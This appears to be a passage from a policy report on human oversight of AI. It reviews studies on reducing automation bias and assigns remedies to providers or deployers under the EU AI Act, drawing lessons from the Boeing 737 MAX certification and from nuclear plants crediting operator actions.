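Many participants in these experiments saw a bare recommendation, had little preparation and faced no consequences for a wrong answer. A better interface, better training or a stronger reason to check the recommendation might have helped them. If so, lawmakers need to know whether the provider or the deployer can make these changes.

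Many studies of ways to improve oversight report only how often people miss the AI's errors, only how often they wrongly override it, or a single score that combines the two. But *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people use AI, argues for measuring both. Most of the oversight studies last a single session.

### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

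An AI system can explain its output, for example by highlighting the part of an image that influenced it most. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. People therefore overrode fewer correct answers but missed more errors. Overall, they were no more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

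*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with 457 clinicians. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73% of written cases correctly. A deliberately biased AI model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points if it also highlighted parts of the X-ray. The highlighted areas were often irrelevant to the diagnosis and should have made the clinicians suspicious, but chance could explain the 2.2-point difference. *AI Consilium* (2026) likewise concludes that the explanations did not remove the harm.

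*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer much easier to check than to work out. The payslip beside the loan recommendation makes checking easier in this way and saves the loan officer time. Highlighting an area on a scan doesn't, because the radiologist still has to read the whole scan. If the haemorrhage tool misses a bleed, it marks nothing, so there is nothing to explain.

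Showing users the AI's uncertainty has worked better so far. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 72 doctors received six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each case, shown with a traffic light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

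The score combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether the doctors caught more errors, rejected good advice less often, or both. The ratings also came from three other AI models rather than from ChatGPT, so the benefit may come largely from a second machine check. A haemorrhage tool that displays only its own confidence could show high confidence in a wrong result, and the radiologist would then have even less reason to look again.

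### Making people judge first or think again

In the haemorrhage example, the required feature withholds the tool's result until the radiologist has entered her own finding. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional judgement before seeing the AI's result agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They should therefore miss fewer of the AI's errors but also override more of its correct outputs. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The researchers were surprised to find that the extra step did not lengthen the task.

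The feature still makes sense for missed bleeds, since the radiologist reads the scan before a missing mark can reassure her. But she may abandon a correct first judgement afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. They changed ratings about as often because they trusted the AI more than themselves as because it had drawn attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason.

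Interfaces can also force people to reflect, for instance by making them wait for an AI system's advice or consider an alternative. These features, called *cognitive forcing functions*, resemble the checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" that doctors use. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions in a study of 199 online participants. People who used them followed wrong advice less often than people who received ordinary explanations, but participants most disliked the versions that worked best. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much disruption can increase mental effort and make people perform worse.

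A prompt on every scan slows radiologists down, and busy ones may learn to click through it, as many Claude Code users seem to do with permission requests. Reserving prompts for risky cases would be better, but someone would then have to predict which cases are risky.

An interface can weaken oversight by making it harder to correct an AI's output than to accept it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people who reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction required extra work. Reviewers will probably also correct fewer errors if they can accept an output with one click but must give a written reason for every override. Requiring reasons may also prevent some careless overrides, so a fairer design would require them for a random sample of both acceptances and overrides.

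### Two studies of oversight interfaces

Each of these experiments changed one or two features. Faas and colleagues instead asked overseers what a whole interface should look like, first in workshops in 2025 and then in a real job.

The 12 workshop participants were students and researchers in computer science or psychology, aged 20 to 32. All had graded student work before, and they worked in groups of three. In a first two-hour session, they did the grading check described earlier and discussed what they needed. In a second session, they built paper models of a better interface.

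All four groups added ways to sort or cluster the answers so that they could concentrate on a subset. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons beside each answer because such buttons encourage people to regrade everything. Another proposal separated finding errors from fixing them. Participants also wanted to see how confident the AI was, share odd answers with colleagues and get reminders to stop.

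Nobody tested the paper models, and some of the designs could make people miss more errors. One participant wanted to start with the grades that had the lowest AI confidence scores, which could leave high-confidence mistakes unchecked. Another looked for undeserved points but felt guilty about taking them away. An overseer who feels this way may correct grades that are too low and leave those that are too high. Faas and colleagues also warn that a human-like AI may increase bias.

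*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and collected four questionnaires. In week 9 they introduced six changes.

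| Change | What it allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Tutors chose which conversations to review, for example by length | Seven of the eight valued the control, but all still found the work repetitive |
| Save for later | Tutors set a conversation aside | Tutors said little about it, though one used it to discuss cases with colleagues |
| Feedback inbox | Tutors received comments on their own reviews | Tutors valued it but wanted comments sooner and more often |
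| Peer sharing | Tutors posted conversations for each other to discuss | It created a sense of community |
| Student messaging | Tutors wrote to a student about a mistake | Some used it to intervene directly, but students could not reply |
| Revised assistant | The assistant received new instructions based on the tutors' comments | Tutors saw that their work could have an effect, but doubted that it usually did |

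After the changes, seven tutors felt more competent at the task and the eighth felt the same. Although they had praised peer sharing, all but one rated the work the same or worse for connecting them with other people. Ratings of how tolerable the workload was also fell somewhat, perhaps because the end of term was near.

The tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface, and the study measured their experience of the work rather than how many errors they caught. It therefore cannot show whether the changes reduced missed errors or led tutors to criticise more good answers. The tutors also skipped reviewing most of the assistant's 2,493 interactions with students.

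The most useful finding for lawmakers is that the tutors had no agreed standard for how the assistant should behave, a problem the researchers could not fix. One tutor noticed a problem in one conversation and then saw the opposite as the problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can only display a standard that someone has already set, so the teaching team, the deployer or the provider has to decide what the assistant should do.

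### Does awareness of automation bias help?

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the awareness duty in Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act as a duty to notify overseers that automation bias exists. Such a notice would be enough only if knowing about over-reliance made people rely on the system less.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested a similar assumption in three experiments. Participants classified fictional tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave the wrong answer for 10 of 60 samples, all with the same 60–40 mix of colours. The last column of the table covers samples with the opposite mix, on which the AI was right. There were only two possible answers, so anyone using the AI who got these wrong had rejected correct advice.

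| Experiment | Information about the AI | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
| | None | 29% | 5% |
| 2 (198 people online) | General warning about errors and bias | 17% | 6% |
| | No warning | 30% | 6% |
| 3 (243 people online) | General warning | 32% | 5% |
| | No warning | 35% | 3% |
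| | Warning, but no AI help | 4% | 13% |

In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, people who were told the AI's error rate followed wrong advice less often than people who were told nothing, though the difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted task. Expressing that rate as "80% correct" did not clearly help. The general warning worked in the second experiment, but when it was repeated in the third, it made no significant difference while people were using the AI. None of the warnings noticeably increased how often people wrongly overrode correct advice.

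Knowing that an AI makes errors may not be enough to catch them. In the third experiment, over 80% of participants in each AI-assisted group said they had noticed errors, and on average these people put the AI's error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They still often failed to reject its wrong answers, and made far more mistakes on the affected samples than people without AI, even though the task was easy without help.

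These warnings were about the AI's errors, whereas Article 14(4)(b) is about the overseer's own tendency to over-rely on the AI. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) used a flight simulator to test training about this tendency, called automation bias. The training reduced commission errors (following wrong advice) but not omission errors (overlooking what the machine did not report). In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people who learned about the bias and were encouraged to verify also did better than people who were only prompted to verify.

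The evidence therefore gives some support to the assumption in Article 14(4)(b) when a system gives wrong advice, but not when it misses a problem, such as a bleed it fails to mark. This is another reason to accept Laux and Ruschemeier's view that providers must check whether their warnings work.

Warnings take almost no time to read, so providers should still give them, and should state the error rate rather than the accuracy. The warnings should also be truthful. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which people warned about bias were less likely to trust a model that was in fact fair. Their own online experiments took about 14 minutes, so they offer little evidence of how a warning affects a radiologist who has seen it every day for a year.

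### Letting people experience failures

Training can also let people see the system fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced wrong diagnoses during training checked the aid's advice more thoroughly afterwards. But they still did not always check enough, and extra checking takes time. Vicente and Matute note that people who see an AI fail early can become too reluctant to use it. This training may therefore increase wrongful overrides.

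Doctors remain vulnerable to AI errors even after general education about AI. The trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which about 70% of them consulted, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors whose advice was free of errors scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained serious errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

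If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the doctors lost about 28 points on those cases. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented an even larger loss. But the trial does show that a hospital can't treat a certificate from such a course as evidence that its doctors will catch errors.

### Accountability and second reviewers

In another flight-simulator experiment, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants missed fewer problems (errors of omission) and followed wrong advice less often (errors of commission). Accountability is one of the few remedies with evidence that it reduces both kinds of error.

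Just telling people that they are responsible may not improve their oversight. In an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, participants chose job applicants with the help of an AI system. Those who learned that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more, but those who were reminded of their responsibility did not. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. This suggests that an on-screen reminder of responsibility is a poor substitute for a manager who reviews some decisions and asks for the reasons. Such reviews take up the manager's and the overseer's time, and may also increase wrongful overrides.

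Accountability may also help professionals less than it helps students. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies but not in four others. All four gave experts tasks that resembled their own work, while five of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check the AI's output. Professionals usually have one already, so remedies that supply motivation may work better in the laboratory than in a hospital. But the radiologists who followed wrong mammogram ratings were professionals too, so a lack of motivation cannot be the whole explanation.

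In the flight simulator crew experiment, pairs were as likely as individuals to overlook problems that the aid had not reported and to follow its wrong instructions. Both members of a pair saw the same aid. A second radiologist is more likely to help if she reads the scan before seeing either the tool's result or her colleague's. Every scan would then need another full reading, so a hospital might reserve this for a random sample and for cases where the first radiologist and the tool disagree.

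### Shorter shifts and smaller caseloads

The evidence for limiting working hours is mixed. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) ran a trial in English breast screening with about 1.2 million women, in which two people read each batch of mammograms. In half of the batches, the second reader worked in the opposite order, so that the two would not be tired at the same point. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with this change and 0.87% without it. Detection also did not fall over the course of a batch, although laboratory research on vigilance had predicted that it would.

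The length and workload of a whole shift may matter more. Hanna and colleagues (2018) examined 2.9 million scans that radiologists had read remotely and found that serious errors were more common on longer and busier shifts. The study was observational, so other differences between the shifts may explain part of the result. Neither study involved AI oversight, and neither shows how often a tired overseer would override a correct output.

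*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that tests of time pressure on people using AI have had ambiguous results, which may depend on the task. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2024), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Time pressure did not make them more likely to abandon a correct estimate for wrong AI advice, but it seemed to make the resulting mistakes larger.

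There appears to be no trial that reduced overseers' caseloads and counted the AI errors they caught. Limiting caseloads is also expensive. A hospital with 600 scans a day needs 10 radiologists if each reads 60 scans, but 15 if each reads 40. Still, the other remedies require some minimum time per case, because a radiologist with thirty seconds per scan cannot form her own judgement before seeing the AI's, however the software is designed.

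### Who can supply each remedy

Only the provider can build explanations into the system and display the system's own uncertainty. A hospital could buy a second AI tool to check the first, as in the traffic-light trial, but it cannot see inside either of them. Only the deployer can hold overseers accountable through regular reviews, assign a second reviewer, and limit shifts and caseloads. The other remedies need both:

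| Remedy | What the provider must do | What the deployer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | Withhold the output until the overseer has entered a finding | Allow time for a full first reading |
| Prompts for reflection | Build the prompts and limit them to risky cases | Allow time to answer them |
| Practice with failures | Supply real cases that the system got wrong | Pay for training hours and repeat the practice |
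| Warnings | State the error rate and the typical mistakes | Add the error rate among its own cases |

The remedies in the table can fail even if each party does what the law most clearly requires. For example, a hospital can organise training but have no examples of the tool's mistakes to train with. A law could close this gap with fairly little burden by requiring providers to give deployers a set of failed cases after each major update, and requiring deployers to practise with them.

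## Aviation: certifying aircraft on assumed pilot responses

Aviation divides responsibility similarly. The manufacturer designs the cockpit, and the airline trains the pilots. Before an airliner can carry passengers, the manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, that the design is safe. To do so, it must predict how pilots will respond to some failures. In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had predicted, and all 346 people on board died.

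### Cockpit rules about what pilots can do

Three US rules link cockpit design to human ability. Rule 25.1302 requires manufacturers to design cockpit equipment so that trained pilots can use it safely. The FAA's guidance on the rule, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), aims to minimise the errors that a design causes and to enable the crew to detect and manage the errors they still make.

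Rule 25.1322 requires alerts to help pilots identify a problem and decide what to do about it. Pilots must be able to notice and understand the alerts easily, even when several go off at once. Rule 25.672 covers automatic systems that help control the aircraft. If one fails, the design must let pilots initially counteract the failure "without requiring exceptional pilot skill or strength", either by switching the system off or by moving the controls in the normal way.

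These are design performance standards, like most of Article 14(4) of the AI Act. Rule 25.672 itself does not define "exceptional" or specify how many seconds a pilot may need. Someone therefore has to decide how an ordinary pilot will respond, and the manufacturer usually makes the first estimate.

### How a prediction about pilots changes the equipment

In a *functional hazard assessment*, the manufacturer lists the ways an aircraft's functions could fail and rates the consequences as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The worse the rating, the rarer the failure must be. European guidance sets the limits at about one per 100,000 flight hours for a major failure, one per 10 million for a hazardous one and one per billion for a catastrophic one. European rules also forbid designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophe.

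A failure's severity rating depends partly on how the pilots respond. If the nose drops unexpectedly and they correct it at once, the passengers are frightened, but if they don't, the aircraft may crash. A *credited human action* is a human response that a safety assessment counts on to prevent or limit harm. Crediting the pilots with a quick correction can lower the rating from catastrophic to major, which allows the manufacturer to use less reliable equipment.

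Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 flight hours, and each false reading leads to a crash unless the pilots respond correctly. If they always do, the failure is classified only as major and the sensor is reliable enough. If they fail one time in ten, an aircraft crashes once in every million flight hours, a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic failure. To stay within that limit, pilots would have to respond correctly at least 9,999 times out of 10,000.

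The manufacturer could instead make the system act only when two sensors agree. If the sensors fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, so the pilots' reliability hardly matters.

AI providers can similarly accept a weaker tool by assuming that its users will catch its errors. Suppose a tool for detecting haemorrhages misses five in every 100. If the provider assumes that radiologists catch 90% of these, it will expect the tool and the radiologists to both miss only one haemorrhage in 200. If radiologists actually catch 40%, the tool and the radiologists will both miss three in 100, six times as many.

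### What Boeing assumed about MCAS

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in investigating both crashes. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how Boeing assessed the software involved.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in tests they tended to push the nose up when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds later.

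Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. It made four assumptions:

- Pilots readily recognise an unwanted control input and can counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Counteracting it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots act immediately to reduce the extra force on the controls.
- Pilots follow the emergency procedures they have learned by heart.

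Boeing made these assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. The assumption about skill and strength repeats the requirement in rule 25.672, so Boeing's assessment assumed what the rule required the design to achieve.

On this basis, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". That rating permitted a design that relied on one sensor.

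Boeing tested the failure on pilots in a simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser at the speed and for the time that MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and feel the control column get heavier. But the engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement, so the pilots did not experience the other warnings that a falsely high reading sets off. These are the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagree.

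The test therefore showed how pilots respond to a moving stabiliser when nothing else seems to be wrong. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and had pilots reassess the hazards in a simulator, but kept the same rating.

### Three crews with the same fault

The first crew to face the problem flew a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia in October 2018. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and the stick shaker ran for the whole flight. The pilots countered several nose-down movements before they noticed that the aircraft was making them automatically. The captain then used the *cutout switches*, which disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected the motor again. The crew worked through three checklists, adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight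 and landed safely.

A different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta on its next flight, on 29 October. They had the same false reading and stick shaker warning, and asked air traffic control to confirm their altitude and speed. After MCAS had lowered the nose twice, they extended the flaps for almost two minutes, and MCAS did not operate while the flaps were out. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered it each time, but their last few corrections were incomplete. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

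On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began reading 59 degrees higher than the right one shortly after take-off. The captain partly countered the first nose-down movement and fully countered the second. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric adjustments to the stabiliser, which suggests someone had switched its motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS lowered the nose again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

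The NTSB concluded that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew who landed safely needed several activations to work out what was happening. The NTSB stressed that its report did not analyse the actions of the pilots who died, which it left to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators. Whether better pilots would have survived doesn't matter for the certification question, because the rating of "major" depended on immediate, correct action by whichever crew was on duty.

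### Where the four seconds came from

Other manufacturers besides Boeing also expected pilots to respond quickly. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from a US association of aircraft manufacturers, traces this expectation to FAA guidance on test flights. Under the guidance, test pilots who deliberately cause a malfunction should wait before correcting it, to allow for the time another pilot would need. The suggested wait is at least one second to recognise the problem and one to three seconds to react. Manufacturers seem to have turned this into a design assumption that any pilot will respond correctly within four seconds.

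An international panel of aviation authorities that reviewed the 737 MAX found no studies to support the pilot response times assumed in the guidance. In several FAA studies, private and other non-airline pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. A NASA study of airline pilots also found response times much longer than those in the guidance, even for events the pilots expected. The panel pointed out that a test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and how to respond, whereas an airline pilot on a routine flight expects none.

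The FAA guidance required manufacturers to justify an assumed pilot recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they could assume one second without evidence, even though that was optimistic.

The industry had known about the broader problem for years. In 2002, a joint FAA-industry study reported that no method existed for estimating how likely a design was to lead to human error. In 2023, GAMA still found no guidance on how to validate assumptions about pilots in a hazard assessment.

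### First a procedure, then a redesign

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual. The revision described the effects of a faulty sensor in more detail, and told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave the motor off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian Airlines crash followed four months later. The new procedure still relied on pilots diagnosing the problem in time, though one crash does not rule out that a better procedure could have worked.

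The FAA (2020) reviewed the aircraft and found that repeated MCAS commands could move the stabiliser so far that pilots could not keep control with the column alone. It also found that a warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator.

Boeing changed the MCAS software so that it compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and stops before the pilots lose the ability to control the aircraft. Boeing also made the missing warning standard, added or revised eight emergency procedures, and proposed more training.

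The FAA's new condition went beyond fixing MCAS and required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. When Boeing and the FAA found another, extremely rare computer fault that still required a timely crew response, Boeing added a monitor to detect and stop the faulty commands.

The FAA's changes after the MCAS crashes strongly support regulating the design, because they removed the need for a fast response rather than trying to make pilots respond faster. But the design rules already existed when Boeing first assessed MCAS, and they did not prevent the crashes, because a design performance standard depends on good evidence about the people who will use the design.

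### What the NTSB recommended

In September 2019, a year before the FAA finished its review, the NTSB (2019) sent it seven recommendations:

1. Require Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX wherever it had assumed an immediate and correct response to an unwanted control input, taking account of every alert the crew might face, and to improve the design, procedures or training where necessary.
2. Require the same of the manufacturers of all other US-certified airliners.
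3. Inform foreign regulators and encourage them to consider doing the same.
4. Develop reliable methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to serious failures.
5. Rewrite the rules and guidance so that manufacturers have to use these methods.
6. Develop design standards for systems that show pilots which failure matters most.
7. Require airliners to have such systems.

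The NTSB called for both evidence about pilots and better design, but did not recommend that regulators require pilots to react faster. It mentioned training only as one of the things a manufacturer might have to change after checking its assumptions.

### A legal duty that may never start

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Part of the Act, now 49 U.S.C. § 44743(b) (*Pilot training requirements*), bars the FAA from certifying a new or modified airliner design unless the manufacturer has shown that it accounted for realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. The assumptions must be based on test data, analysis or other technical validation, and must reflect the scientific consensus among human factors experts. The rule covers designs with 30 or more passenger seats and their cargo versions.

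This duty is not a human performance standard, because a slow pilot does not breach it. It is also weaker than a joint performance standard, because the manufacturer only has to justify the assumed response time and may be able to do so through analysis, without testing any pilots.

The duty starts only on the day after the FAA issues certain other regulations. Under section 119(c)(6) of the Act, these are the regulations that are needed to carry out an expert review's recommendations and that the head of the FAA considers necessary for safety. If the head of the FAA considers none necessary, the duty never starts.

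The FAA does not appear to have issued these regulations. Its *Certification Reform Efforts*, a list updated in March 2025, mentions guidance on keeping an aircraft on a safe path as a step towards meeting section 119, but no regulation on response times. The FAA's final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) covers how manufacturers assess hazards. The FAA linked the proposed rule to the 2020 Act but described its purpose as reducing the risk from undetected failures. A June 2026 proposal would modernise the certification rules, but the U.S. Department of Transportation describes it as deregulatory and expects it to reduce costs. Almost six years after Congress passed the Act, the duty to justify response times probably does not yet bind any manufacturer.

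The required scientific consensus may not exist either. *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities* (Abbott, 2021), a presentation given two months after the Act, reported that the agency was only starting a literature review on how quickly pilots respond to alerts. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), a study for the FAA, examined 20 incident reports and five accidents, but described the crews' decisions without measuring response times. A single figure for response time would probably be wrong anyway, since the time depends on the malfunction, the circumstances and the pilot. It makes more sense to require each manufacturer to test its own assumption, as GAMA recommends.

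Until the FAA has set the training for a new airliner, Section 44743 also bars the manufacturer from offering customers rebates tied to how much training pilots will need. A company that has promised buyers short training has a financial reason to assume that pilots will cope without more of it. AI providers who advertise tools that "anyone can use" have a similar incentive.

### Do better alerts solve the problem?

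Congress set a firmer requirement for alerts in section 44744, which bars the FAA from certifying a new airliner design unless its alerting system distinguishes between warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew decide what to do first. The section exempts designs whose manufacturers applied for certification before 27 December 2020. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the FAA had excused the 737 MAX from parts of the existing alerting rule after Boeing argued that full compliance was impractical.

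Congress instead required specific safety enhancements for the 737 MAX. New aircraft must have them starting one year after the FAA certifies the 737-10, the largest version, and no 737 MAX may fly without them starting three years after that certification. The FAA (2025) plans to certify the enhancements on the 737-10 first, then on the other versions, and to monitor their installation on aircraft already in service.

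The evidence that alerts help is mixed. *Human Factors Observations in Flightcrew Response to System Failure Events*, Perez Gago's 2025 MIT thesis, analysed official accident and incident investigations from 2000 to 2024. Alert messages were associated with better responses to hydraulic and electrical failures, but made little difference when the instruments, navigation or automatic flight systems failed, which pilots handled particularly badly. Serious events are not a random sample of failures, so the figures don't show how often pilots cope with failures overall. The pattern still makes sense, because a message like "Hydraulic pressure low" describes the fault, whereas a false sensor reading can produce half a dozen messages about its effects.

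AI systems resemble the complex systems more than the hydraulic ones. If an AI agent relies on one wrong figure in a customer's file, its overseer may see a rejected payment, an overdue invoice and an unusual email, each with its own alert. A design rule that requires the system to trace these alerts to the wrong figure will help her more than one that only requires alerts.

### Which pilots should take the test?

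As with medical devices, the people in the test should resemble the real users. Manufacturers' test pilots are easy to recruit but unusually skilled. The Act requires evaluations to include airline pilots with different levels of experience, and the FAA adopted this practice in late 2021 for the evaluations it uses to help set training requirements.

GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) gives manufacturers more detailed, voluntary advice on testing cockpit designs. It recommends three to five crews, at least one of them from the regulator. Some pilots should have close to the minimum flying hours for the aircraft and others more than 3,000. The manufacturer should mix captains and first officers and, where practical, include people from two or three regions or language backgrounds. Anyone who helped design the cockpit or write the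 test scenarios should not take part. The pilots need enough training to rule out ignorance as the cause of an error, but not so much on any one alert that they expect it.

This is a clear improvement on testing with insiders, but such a small test can't justify assuming a high success rate. If five crews all respond correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. To support the failure rate of one in 10,000 in the earlier sensor example, about 30,000 crews would all have to respond correctly. Testing five crews can reveal a confusing set of alerts, and might have done so for MCAS, but if an aircraft is safe only if pilots respond almost perfectly, the manufacturer should change the aircraft.

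Recruiting more airline pilots is expensive, and GAMA warns that repeated emergencies in a simulator can tire pilots and reduce their confidence. Pilots may also learn a response that would be wrong in the aircraft they normally fly.

### When experience saves the aircraft

Training still matters. The accidents that Chandra and colleagues examined include US Airways flight 1549, whose crew landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds disabled both engines, and Qantas flight 32, whose crew landed safely in 2010 after an engine broke apart and damaged many other systems. Experienced crews made sound, timely decisions, but time pressure and a heavy workload could make responses worse.

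These cases support requiring airlines to train pilots and give them practice. They do not support assuming that every crew will do as well, because the study covered only five accidents, all selected by the FAA, and experience is hard to measure. An airline can improve its pilots' chances in an emergency that nobody foresaw, but the manufacturer is better placed to prevent emergencies caused by failures it did foresee.

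### How far the comparison with AI goes

Boeing could not safely assume that licensed pilots would respond immediately, even though they practise emergencies in simulators and usually work in pairs. An AI provider has even less reason to assume this of an office worker who has taken a one-hour course. But the comparison applies only to urgent decisions, and many AI overseers review cases that can wait.

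The FAA also regulates few manufacturers and can examine each design closely. Its staff spent more than 60,000 hours reviewing the 737 MAX before it returned to service. No regulator could spend that long on each of several thousand AI tools, so most providers would have to collect the evidence themselves, and the regulator could check only a sample.

Aviation also has far better data about failures than AI does. Investigators could tell from flight recorders that MCAS had reactivated five seconds after the pilots' corrections, but an AI tool's logs rarely show how carefully someone checked its output. The pilots could also feel that something was wrong, whereas a radiologist gets no such signal when an AI tool misses a bleed.

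Assumptions about human responses are much easier to test for many AI systems than for airliners, because a hospital can plant known errors in routine work, while an airliner manufacturer needs a simulator and a crew for every attempt. A law could require a provider that assumes radiologists will catch its tool's misses to state what percentage it assumes they will catch, and to support that figure with such a test. Lawmakers should also put the starting date in the law itself, so that the duty doesn't depend on regulations that an agency may never issue.

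## Nuclear power and process plants: when a safety case may rely on an operator

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond immediately to an MCAS failure. A nuclear company that wants to count on an operator's response has to show how long it takes and how much time is available. Refineries and chemical works may claim only limited protection from an operator. Companies in both industries make these claims in some form of *safety case*, a documented argument that a plant is safe enough to run.

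### When operators replaced fire barriers

In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged cables for both safety equipment and its backup. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded with rules to keep one set of shutdown equipment free of fire damage. Where both sets ran through the same area, a plant could separate them with a barrier that resists fire for three hours. Or it could install fire detectors and sprinklers, along with either a one-hour barrier or 20 feet of clear space.

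In the early 1990s a common barrier material, Thermo-Lag, proved unable to resist fire for as long as required. Some plants left it in place and planned to send operators out during a fire to work valves and circuit breakers by hand, often without the NRC's approval. In 2002 the NRC told the industry that this broke the rules, and an industry representative replied that the practice was widespread.

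The NRC began drafting a rule to accept operator actions in place of physical protection under set conditions, but abandoned it because plants would still have filed many requests for exemptions. The campaign group NIRS opposed the change and pointed out that most of the more than 400 comments the NRC had received on an earlier draft were against letting operators replace physical protection.

Critics of AI oversight worry about the same substitution, in which a company promises that someone will step in instead of fixing the machine. The NRC still permits this substitution case by case. Its staff judge requests with the help of the NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), which sets a demanding test because the operator is replacing barriers and sprinklers that rarely fail.

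### Feasible and reliable

Under the 2007 guide, a credited human action must be feasible and reliable. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that the action can be done in the time available, so it is feasible. For the action to be reliable, different crews must be able to repeat it dependably as conditions vary.

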